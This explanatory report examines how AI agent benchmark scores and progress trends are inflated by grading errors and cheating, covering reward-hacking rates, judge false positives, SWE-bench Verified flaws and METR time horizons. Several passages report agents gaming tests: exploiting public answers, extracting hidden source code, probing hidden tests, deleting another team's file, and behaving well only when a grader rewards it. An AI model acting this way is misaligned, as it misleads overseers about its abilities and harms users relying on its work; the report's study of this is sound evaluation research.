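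Vaughan, in *Evaluation Exploitation in Codex CLI Workflows*, reports that a study of 13 agents recorded 403 exploitative runs out of 1,326, or 30.4%. The study also found a Spearman correlation of 0.77 between capability and exploitation. Spearman correlation compares rankings, and a value of 1 would mean that the agents ranked in the same order on both measures.

With only 13 agents, differences between developers could produce some of this correlation. GPT models exploited the public test in 61.0% of runs and Claude models in 27.3%, so the result depends partly on where each family's models fall in the capability ranking. The setting also encouraged cheating, because the agents had the answers at hand and the simulated user kept asking for a higher public score. When the user applied more pressure, agents first exploited the test at about round 4 on average, down from about round 20. In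 a controlled test, adding one sentence that prohibited using the public answers reduced exploitation from 100% to 8.3%.

Other studies have found mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero's survey, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists three. Cursor found that cheating generally increased with capability, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench also found an increase, except among Claude models. SpecBench, which uses long programming tasks, found that more capable models cheated less.

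Task difficulty could explain part of the disagreement. According to Rogero, both Thaman and METR found that models that do not cheat on ordinary tasks may cheat on harder versions. A fixed set of tasks is easier for a more capable model, which therefore has less need for shortcuts. But testers usually replace benchmarks once models do well on them, and cheating could return on the harder replacements. A trend line that joins results from several benchmarks could then include more cheating at the end than at the beginning, even if each new model cheats less on the old tasks.

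Cheating rates vary so much between models and tasks that testers can't assume cheating adds the same amount to every model's score. The evidence also doesn't support a general rule that more capable models cheat more. To find out whether cheating distorts a trend, testers have to audit runs from older models as well as the newest ones.

### The lowest rates so far

The latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely cheat in at least one independent test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tests 20 models for "reward hacking", a common name for this kind of cheating. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks.

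| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the two GPT models and the two Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's own page. The others come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

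Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan counts both tampering with a scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is a serious fault, but it is not the same as obtaining a test's answers. These rates are therefore not shares of undeserved passes, and subtracting 62.8% from Gemini 3.8 Flash's benchmark scores would not give its real performance.

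OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra also reports a decline in more serious misbehaviour between its own models. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for such behaviour as Sol. OpenAI warns that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, limits what such results can show.

### What a fall in detected cheating can mean

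The simplest explanation for a low rate of cheating is that developers have trained their models to cheat less. A model may also have learned when cheating is likely to be penalised, in which case it could behave differently in tests than elsewhere.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking if it adjusts its behaviour to what it believes a grader rewards. This differs from cheating, because a reward-seeking model may behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour, and a model can cheat out of habit without considering the grader.

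To measure reward-seeking, they changed what a model believed. They wrote artificial documents, such as news articles and academic papers, stating that graders preferred one style of programming and that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated the grader gap:

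grader gap = rate of style f when the grader prefers f − rate of style f when the grader prefers the opposite

In both terms, the leadership and the grader have opposite preferences. The preferences need to conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that its user shared it. If the model uses the style in 80% of its answers when it believes that the grader prefers it, and in 20% when it believes that the leadership does, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour.

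Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training progressed, while comparisons without a grader changed little. As a check, they measured a model that other researchers had trained to cheat. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

The effect extended to honesty in one test, where a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. Late in training, whether the model kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion. This belief made little difference early in training.

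A reward-seeking model could therefore get a low cheating rate when it recognises that it is being tested for cheating. The experiment used intermediate versions of o3, so it does not show that this explains GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%. But the rate alone is not enough to tell whether a model avoids cheating everywhere or only when it expects a penalty.

This distinction matters less for a benchmark score than for safety. If an agent did the task properly because it expected the grader to punish cheating, its pass is still valid. But a low cheating rate on one test may not carry over to another benchmark, because an agent that behaves well when it expects someone to examine its methods may cheat when it believes that only the final result counts.

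A low rate can also mean that the detector missed the cheating. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes HackBench, Meta's test of whether models can find cheating in 169 recorded runs by research agents. People checked every case, but researchers inserted the cheating in 128 of them. A typical run has more than a million characters, and often only one of its hundreds of commands is part of the cheating. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an F1 score of about 65 out of 100, and all but one of the other models scored below 53. The score measures how well a model identifies the exact commands, not the share of cheating runs it catches, but it suggests that a monitor reading long runs will miss some cheating and flag some honest work.

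*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in command-line tasks so that a program, rather than a monitor, can detect when an agent takes one. This makes the measured rate of cheating more reliable for the planted shortcuts, but an agent that cheats in another way could still go undetected.

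## How do grading errors change a success rate and a trend?

Grading errors push low success rates up and high ones down. If a grader's error rates stay the same every year, a real improvement looks smaller than it was. So, apart from chance, reported progress can exceed real progress only if the grader's error rates differ between the old agent and the new one. Several studies have found such differences, although some of these differences hide progress instead of exaggerating it.

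### A formula for the published rate

Let p be an agent's true success rate, s the grader's recall and f its false positive rate. Successful runs make up a share p of the total, and the grader passes s of them. Failed runs make up the remaining 1 − p, and the grader passes f of those. On average, the published rate q is the sum of the two:

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

For the booking agent in the first section, p was 0.4, s was 0.9 and f was 0.2, so q was 0.36 + 0.12, or 48%. The table shows what the same grader would report for weaker and stronger agents. This grader and all other figures in this section without a named study are invented.

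| True success rate | Published success rate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.5% | +18.5 |
| 30% | 41% | +11 |
| 50% | 55% | +5 |
| 80% | 76% | −4 |

A weak agent fails often, which gives the grader many chances to pass a failure by mistake. A strong agent has few failures but many successes, some of which the grader wrongly fails. The two kinds of error cancel when f·(1 − p) equals (1 − s)·p, which happens at

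p = f / (f + 1 − s)

For this grader, the crossing point is 0.2 / 0.3, or about 67%. The grader overstates the success rate of any agent whose true rate is below that level and understates it for any agent whose true rate is above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which f is 0.3 and s is 0.9, so the crossing point is 75%.

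Real judges differ widely in their crossing points, the true success rate below which a judge overstates an agent's success and above which it understates it. With the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured on their in-house runs, WebVoyager's judge using GPT-4o would overstate the success rate of any agent whose true rate is below about 65%. Their own Universal Verifier rarely passes a failed run, so its crossing point is only about 3%, and it would understate the success rate of almost every agent worth testing.

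### One reported gain, several explanations

Suppose an agent's true rate changes from p₁ to p₂ while s and f stay the same. Subtracting one published rate from the other gives

q₂ − q₁ = (s − f)·(p₂ − p₁)

Since s − f is less than 1 for any imperfect grader, constant error rates shrink the measured gain. With s at 0.9 and f at 0.2, the published rates show only 70% of the true gain, so a rise from 30% to 50% appears as a rise from 41% to 55%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality by s − f, using its older name from medical testing, Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that passes failures as often as successes, which gives every agent the same score.

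The published rate could also rise from 41% to 55% without any improvement in the agent. If the true rate stays at 30% while f doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the second published rate is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 55%. The next table gives other possibilities. In every row, the true rate in the first year is 30%, s is 0.9 in both years, and the published rates are 41% and 55%.

| f in the first year | f in the second year | True rate in the second year | True change in points |
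|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 56% | +26 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | +20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 42% | +12 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 30% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 22% | −8 |

The published rates alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. A tester who knows s and f for each year can correct for grading errors by solving the formula for p. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen in 1978. Finding s and f requires checking a sample of runs by hand.

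A small rise in f is not enough to exaggerate real progress. The error in a single published rate, q − p, is f·(1 − p) − (1 − s)·p. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows that the error in a comparison is the difference between the errors in the two rates. When an agent improves from 30% to 50% while f stays at 0.2 and s at 0.9, the error in its score falls from 11 points to 5. To keep the error at 11 points, f would have to rise to 0.32. If f rises to a value below 0.32, the grader has become more lenient, but the reported gain is still smaller than the real one.

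Crayton also found that such errors distorted a real comparison. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims about them. The rate of flagged answers was 9.3 percentage points higher when a follow-up message expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than when it neutrally asked the model to reconsider. With a separate LLM rater, which served as the reference, the difference on the same cases was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Using the rater instead of the scorer reduced the difference from 11.3 points to 7.0 in a second comparison and hardly changed it in a third.

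The scorer's false positive rate ranged from 2.6% for one type of prompt to 33.3% for another, even though its overall F1 score in the same balanced sample was high, at 0.916. The groups were too small to establish that these rates differed, which is a common problem. Crayton estimates that distinguishing a false positive rate of 20% from one of 30% takes 292 negative cases in each group. For agents, that would mean 292 failed runs from the old model and 292 from the new one. Several of the audits described earlier had 100 to 150 runs in total.

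### Errors that favour one agent

Grading errors can also reverse the ranking of two agents tested on the same day if the grader passes their failures at different rates. Suppose agent A truly succeeds in 45% of runs and agent B in 40%, and the grader passes 90% of each agent's successes. If it also passes 10% of A's failures but 30% of B's, perhaps because B describes its work more confidently, A scores 46% and B scores 54%.

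Fiedler found a reversal of this kind with two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but grades from two LLM judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges marked Gemma's right answers correct only slightly more often than its wrong ones, with s − f at 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. The models answered single questions, but the formula applies to agents' runs in the same way.

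The closest evidence for agents comes from the Fara-7B and GPT-5 runs that Rosset and colleagues regraded with their Universal Verifier. The table uses the verifier's verdicts as the correct grades and shows how often each benchmark's own judge passed a failed run, and GPT-5's lead over Fara-7B in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Failed Fara-7B runs passed | Failed GPT-5 runs passed | GPT-5's lead, benchmark's judge | GPT-5's lead, verifier |
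|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 60% | 72% | 16.0 | 33.1 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 23% | 49% | 29.8 | 32.8 |
| WebTailBench | 25% | 49% | 22.9 | 16.7 |

The judges were more lenient with the stronger agent, GPT-5, on all three benchmarks, but this exaggerated its lead on only one. On WebTailBench, extra false passes raised GPT-5's measured lead over Fara-7B to 23 points. The lead would have measured about 10 points if the judge had made errors on GPT-5's runs at the same rates as on Fara-7B's. On WebVoyager, the judge passed so many of both agents' failures that half of GPT-5's lead disappeared, despite the greater leniency toward GPT-5. The verifier's own error rates may also differ between the two agents, so its figures for the lead are uncertain too.

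### Mistakes that are harder to spot

GPT-5's higher rates fit a wider pattern in which graders pass a larger share of a stronger model's failures. Iyengar (2026) measured this in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using the original tests as the grader and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, 1.5% passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by this rate nearly matched the ranking by ability (Spearman correlation of 0.97).

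In an earlier study, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that a program that passes the original tests is more likely to be wrong if a weaker model wrote it. This seems to contradict Iyengar's result, but they can both be true because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, and the earlier study measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model and a strong model each write 1,000 programs, and 900 of the weak model's are wrong but only 100 of the strong model's. At the rates Iyengar measured, about 14 of the weak model's wrong programs pass and 31 of the strong model's do. If all the correct programs pass too, wrong ones make up 12% of the weak model's passing programs and 3% of the strong model's.

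A large rise in f can have little effect on a trend. In this example, false passes add 1.4 points to the weak model's score and 3.1 to the strong model's, so a twentyfold increase in f adds less than two points to an 80-point improvement.

LLM judges can have a similar weakness on a larger scale. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models graded each other's answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their mistakes easier to detect, while strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

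A change in f, the share of failures graded as successes, would distort a trend by an amount that depends on how often the agents still fail. Suppose f rises from 0.32 for an old model to 0.83 for a new one, while s, the share of successes graded correctly, is 0.9 for both. On an easier benchmark, a true improvement from 50% to 80% would appear as 61% to 89%, a gain of 28 points instead of 30. On a hard benchmark, a true improvement from 10% to 30% would appear as 38% to 85%, a gain of 47 points instead of 20.

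When a grader passes more of a stronger model's wrong answers, testers can sometimes correct for this by adjusting the pass mark, though ordinary software tests don't have one. Iyengar compared the scores that 19 reward models, which rate answers on a numerical scale, gave to a large and a small version of Llama 3.1. With the same pass mark for both versions, 16 of the 19 passed more of the larger version's wrong answers. When the pass mark was set separately for each version so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did, which is what chance would produce.

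### The best of many graded runs

Many systems now make several attempts at a task and submit one that a grader has passed. If a developer starts using this method when it releases a new model, the published score can rise even if the new model is no better than the old one.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for the simplest version, in which the system makes N independent attempts at a task and submits a random one from those that passed. The chance that at least one attempt passes is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Any attempt that passed is a real success with probability s·p / q, which is the grader's precision. The chance of submitting a real success is therefore

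(s·p / q) · (1 − (1 − q)^N)

The table applies this to the invented grader and an agent whose true success rate is 30% on every task. The middle column is the score if the same grader also marks the submission.

| Attempts | Score from the same grader | Submissions that really succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0% | 27.0% |
| 3 | 79.5% | 52.3% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 65.5% |

The first figure in the last column is 27% because the grader wrongly rejects a tenth of the successful attempts, and the system then submits nothing. More attempts help the user, but the true rate cannot exceed the grader's precision, which is 65.9% here. If a developer reported one attempt for last year's system and ten for this year's, the score would rise by 58.5 points, while the true rate would rise by 38.5.

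Real tasks also vary in difficulty, which makes extra attempts less useful than in this example. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. Iyengar's figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. If an agent cannot do a task, each extra attempt only adds another chance of a grading error.

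Stroebl and colleagues found that extra attempts can leave users worse off. They counted a benefit for each correct program and a penalty for each wrong one that passed the tests. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing was free. This was because tasks that needed many attempts tended to be the hard ones, where a pass was more likely to be false. They could see this only because they checked the chosen programs with more thorough tests. When evaluators use the same tests to choose a program and to score it, every mistake that affects the choice also affects the score.

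### Training and wording

Training against a grader could also raise f, since a model may learn whatever the grader rewards. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of this problem and found that the type of error matters more than how common it is. Random errors mostly slow learning down, but the dangerous errors are false passes that a model can learn to produce.

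In one study, a model was trained on a weak judge's verdicts about medical answers. During training, the share of newly credited rubric items that were credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, the share showed no such trend. In another study, weak programming tests inflated training rewards, but false passes did not become more common over 800 steps.

A benchmark score would rise for this reason only if the benchmark's grader had the same weakness as the grader used in training. Two graders can share a weakness. In a third study, models trained against judges that reason before answering also fooled the separate judge that researchers used to check the results. But Gupta and Joshi found no training studies that involved graders of agents' work, so the size of this effect on agent benchmarks is unknown.

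Invented claims of progress can also raise f. In *Gaming the Judge*, they nearly doubled GPT-4o's false positive rate, about the same proportional increase as in the example where none of the reported progress was real. But the experiment does not show that newer agents mislead judges more than older ones do.

### Harder tasks, better judges and repaired tests

Harder tasks do not seem to make judges more lenient. Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a problem's difficulty and f. Recall fell on harder problems, partly because the judges solved some problems incorrectly and then rejected correct answers that differed from their own. A harder benchmark can still have a more inflated score, because agents fail more of its tasks and so there are more failures that judges can pass by mistake.

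Better judges lower f, but switching to one can hide progress in published scores. On Rosset and colleagues' in-house runs, changing WebVoyager's judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 reduced f from 45% to 10% and recall from 76% to 56%. At those rates, an agent with a true success rate of 40% would score 57% with the old judge and 28% with the new one. If the agent improved to 60% and the judge changed too, its published score would fall from 57% to 38%. To avoid this, testers have to regrade the older agent's runs with the new judge.

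Adding more judges reduces grading errors less reliably than using a better judge. Iyengar compared a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts drawn from a pool of eight judges. On graduate-level science questions, the majority passed about a quarter fewer wrong answers. On mathematics problems, it passed slightly more, 53.4% instead of 50.7%, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

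Repairing a benchmark has the same effect on a trend as using a stricter judge. For example, a new agent graded with the stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified would look worse than it is when its score is compared with old scores.

Comparing benchmark scores with an outside standard can show whether grading errors have changed over time. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of software projects reviewed repairs that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests and would have rejected about half of them. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the share of repairs the maintainers would accept was on average about 24 points below the benchmark score, and it rose 9.6 points a year more slowly. If error rates had stayed constant, the gap should have narrowed as the agents improved. A widening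 gap would mean that the tests' errors, measured against the maintainers' standard, had changed in favour of newer agents, but METR considers the evidence for this trend weaker than the evidence for the average gap.

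## How does an inflated score become a claim about progress?

An inflated score becomes a claim about progress when someone compares it with an older score or a rival's and ignores differences in how testers graded the two. Leaderboards, launch announcements, news reports and forecasts tend to leave out details about grading, which can affect a comparison more than the differences between the models do. In 2026, METR tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On METR's best-known measure, the newer model's result was either about twice the older one's or more than twenty times as high, depending on whether cheated runs counted as successes.

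### Leaderboards and launch tables

A grader's verdict comes with a trajectory that shows how the agent earned it, but a leaderboard may keep only the average score. Readers then can't see the harness, the number of attempts, the grader's error rates or whether anyone looked for cheating. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of benchmark results, gives some of these details. It labels the benchmark "Flawed" and discloses that Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks and significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. Anyone who compares a score from before the upgrade with one from after it, without knowing about the change, could mistake a better harness for a better model. If leaderboards published an audit trail with each score, readers could check these details themselves.

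Launch tables often combine figures from several testers. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) reported that the model beat the best competitor on 17 of 18 benchmarks, by a median of 13.1 points. Anthropic had run Mythos in its own harness and taken the competitors' figures from their developers' publications. The leads may therefore reflect differences in harness, number of attempts and rules on cheating, as well as differences between the models. R&D World explains this in a note, but people can easily repeat the "17 of 18" figure without it.

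Some developers disclose more. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, states that agents could cheat on all four of the agent benchmarks it uses by finding reference solutions on the web or in a project's version history. Poolside removed the leaked history, used a judge to check its models' runs for this kind of cheating, reviewed the results by hand and found no significant cases. Such care can put a developer at a disadvantage. If a rival's agents used the leaks on the unpatched benchmarks, they would score higher for that reason alone, and readers comparing the percentages could not tell why.

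### Web agents with scores near 90%

By early 2025, the developers of two browser agents, OpenAI's Operator and the open-source Browser Use, had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. *An Illusion of Progress* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 websites, and tested both agents and four others on it. At least two people labelled every run, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers also graded the runs with WebJudge, an LLM judge they built for the benchmark.

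| Agent | Success rate, people | Success rate, WebJudge with GPT-4o | Success rate, WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |

Operator and Browser Use both scored nearly 90% on WebVoyager, but on the new tasks Operator scored 61% and Browser Use 30%. A company choosing between them by their WebVoyager scores would have seen almost no difference, although Operator completed about twice as many of the new tasks.

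Grading errors explain only part of these falls, because the new tasks are also harder. To compare their difficulty, Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that enters one Google query, opens a result and checks whether the answer is there. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. People graded the WebVoyager sample, so the 51% did not come from a lenient automated judge. In the main experiment, Xue and colleagues also told agents not to use Google Search, which removed this shortcut.

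There is evidence of grading errors too. On the Online-Mind2Web runs, WebVoyager's judge agreed with people only 73.9% of the time when it used GPT-4o, and false statements in the agents' final answers often led it to mark failed runs as successes. Browser Use's published score came from that judge. But Xue and colleagues did not regrade the original WebVoyager runs, so their data can't separate the two causes.

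The runs that Rosset and colleagues regraded let us roughly separate the effect of the grader from that of the tasks for a different agent, GPT-5. It scored 42 points higher on WebVoyager under the benchmark's own judge than on Online-Mind2Web under the stricter Universal Verifier. About 20 of those points come from the change of grader and 22 from the change of tasks. For the weaker Fara-7B, the same calculation attributes 37 points to the grader and 22 to the tasks. The verifier wrongly fails some successful runs, so these figures probably overstate the grader's share for both agents.

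The human grades also change how much progress the newer agents appear to have made. SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, did as well as three of them. With 300 tasks, chance alone can move a score by about five points in either direction, so the order of those four agents means little. Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7 did about twice as well as SeeAct. Operator and Browser Use had nearly identical scores on WebVoyager, even though only Operator was a real improvement over SeeAct.

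### SWE-bench Verified, from launch to withdrawal

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) connects the benchmark to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing dangerous capabilities. The ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for autonomy. Developers also began to report SWE-bench Verified scores routinely when they launched models, so the same score could serve as evidence of both progress and risk.

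In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark.

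OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description did not request. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other faults.

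The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. An agent that failed these tasks but solved all the others would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. Some of the slowdown in 2025 and early 2026 may therefore have come from the tests rather than the models.

Scores also rose because the tasks and their solutions are public, and some had appeared in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for memorized content. All three could reproduce solutions or exact wording from some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task and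 its solution when given only the task's identification number.

The grader is right to pass a remembered repair that works, but it is a mistake to treat that pass as evidence that the model can repair unfamiliar software. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months, so memory could produce a gain of that size. The actual gain may still be real, since older models may have remembered solutions too.

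OpenAI's audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong repairs. Yu, Cao and colleagues looked for wrong repairs that had passed, and found enough to lower the leading agents' scores by 14.6 points on average. SWE-bench Verified therefore had faults that distorted scores in both directions. None of these studies measured all the faults on the same runs, so there is no corrected trend for the benchmark's 18 months as a standard measure.

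OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It found fewer cases of models remembering solutions on that benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete repair. But agents have since retrieved known solutions while working on SWE-bench Pro, so a chart that switches to it would replace inflation from remembered solutions with inflation from retrieved ones.

### One model, three time horizons

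METR's measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent is likely to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task, reviews any runs that look like cheating and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and h is the time horizon, the curve can be written as

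ln(p / (1 − p)) = b · log₂(h / t)

The slope b describes how much success falls each time the task's length doubles. When t equals h, the right side is zero, so p is 50%.

A few long tasks can have a large effect on h. Suppose b is 0.6 and the only evidence is five tasks of 16 hours each. If the agent passes two, the formula gives a time horizon of about 10 hours. Three passes give about 26 hours and four give about 79, so two false passes would raise the estimate nearly eightfold. In METR's real calculation, results on shorter tasks limit such swings. But if an agent passes nearly all of the short tasks, the estimate of where its success rate falls to 50% depends only on the longest ones. If it passes most of those too, METR has to extend the curve beyond the longest task it has tested.

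METR's original task set had few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, counts only 14 between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models advanced during 2025. METR later added longer tasks but still warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

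| Treatment of cheated runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding the cheated runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Excluding them may also make the estimated time horizon too long, since it removes failures if Sol cheated mainly on tasks it could not do. Counting them as failures could make the estimate too short, because Sol might have completed some of those tasks honestly, as agents did on Dreadnode's security puzzles once the instructions ruled out shortcuts. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

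The choice of how to count cheating had mattered less for GPT-5.4 a few months earlier. In an AI-generated article that relays METR's preliminary results, Smith gives that model a time horizon of 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours if it counts as success. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, the time horizon roughly doubled, from 5.7 hours to 11.3, when cheating counted as failure, but rose from about 13 hours to more than 270 when it counted as success. The rule affects the measured rate of progress as well as each model's result because cheating added far more to the newer model's time horizon. The confidence intervals are so wide that even the doubling is uncertain.

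### News reports and forecasts

The hours in METR's time horizon measure how long a task takes a person, and agents usually finish much faster. Smith instead describes the time horizon as how long a model can operate on its own before its performance degrades, a reading METR explicitly rejects on its own page. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains the hours correctly and includes the effect of the scoring rule and the confidence interval.

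Reports also differ on how fast the time horizon is growing. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says METR found that AI gets "twice as good" about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. The figures probably differ because they cover different periods. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year more recently, which correspond to doubling times of 7.6 and 3.6 months. With a slope of 0.6, doubling the time horizon raises an agent's chance of success on a task at the old time horizon from 50% to about 65%, so it doesn't make the agent twice as good.

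Forecasters rely heavily on METR's chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the chart the best benchmark available for predicting when very capable AI will arrive. foxphilip's LessWrong post *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research on AI capabilities and risks. The post takes the recent growth rate as a sign that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, may be about three years away.

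A forecast of this kind needs a starting point and a growth rate, and grading errors can affect both. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when an agent's time horizon will reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, and assumes that it doubles every four months. From Sol's 11.3 hours, reaching 167 hours takes between 15 and 16 months. From 71 hours, it takes about five months, and 270 hours is already past the target.

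If grading errors doubled every model's time horizon, the growth rate would still be right and the forecast would be only four months too early. If they affected the newest models most, the growth rate would also be too high, and the error would increase with every month of the forecast. Readers can't tell these two cases apart from a chart with one point per model unless it also shows each model's time horizon under the other scoring rules.

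In November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

### Scores in risk assessments

Risk assessors can avoid relying on a single number. When METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models, it cited a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend. It could not use Sol's time horizon this way, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these, it inferred that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. It concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach the "Critical" level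 for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework.

That reasoning is sensible, but OpenAI supplied the other scores, and METR does not report how carefully anyone had checked those runs for cheating. A long-term trend is also poor evidence against a sudden jump, because projecting it forward assumes that no jump has happened. OpenAI had to approve the published report, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

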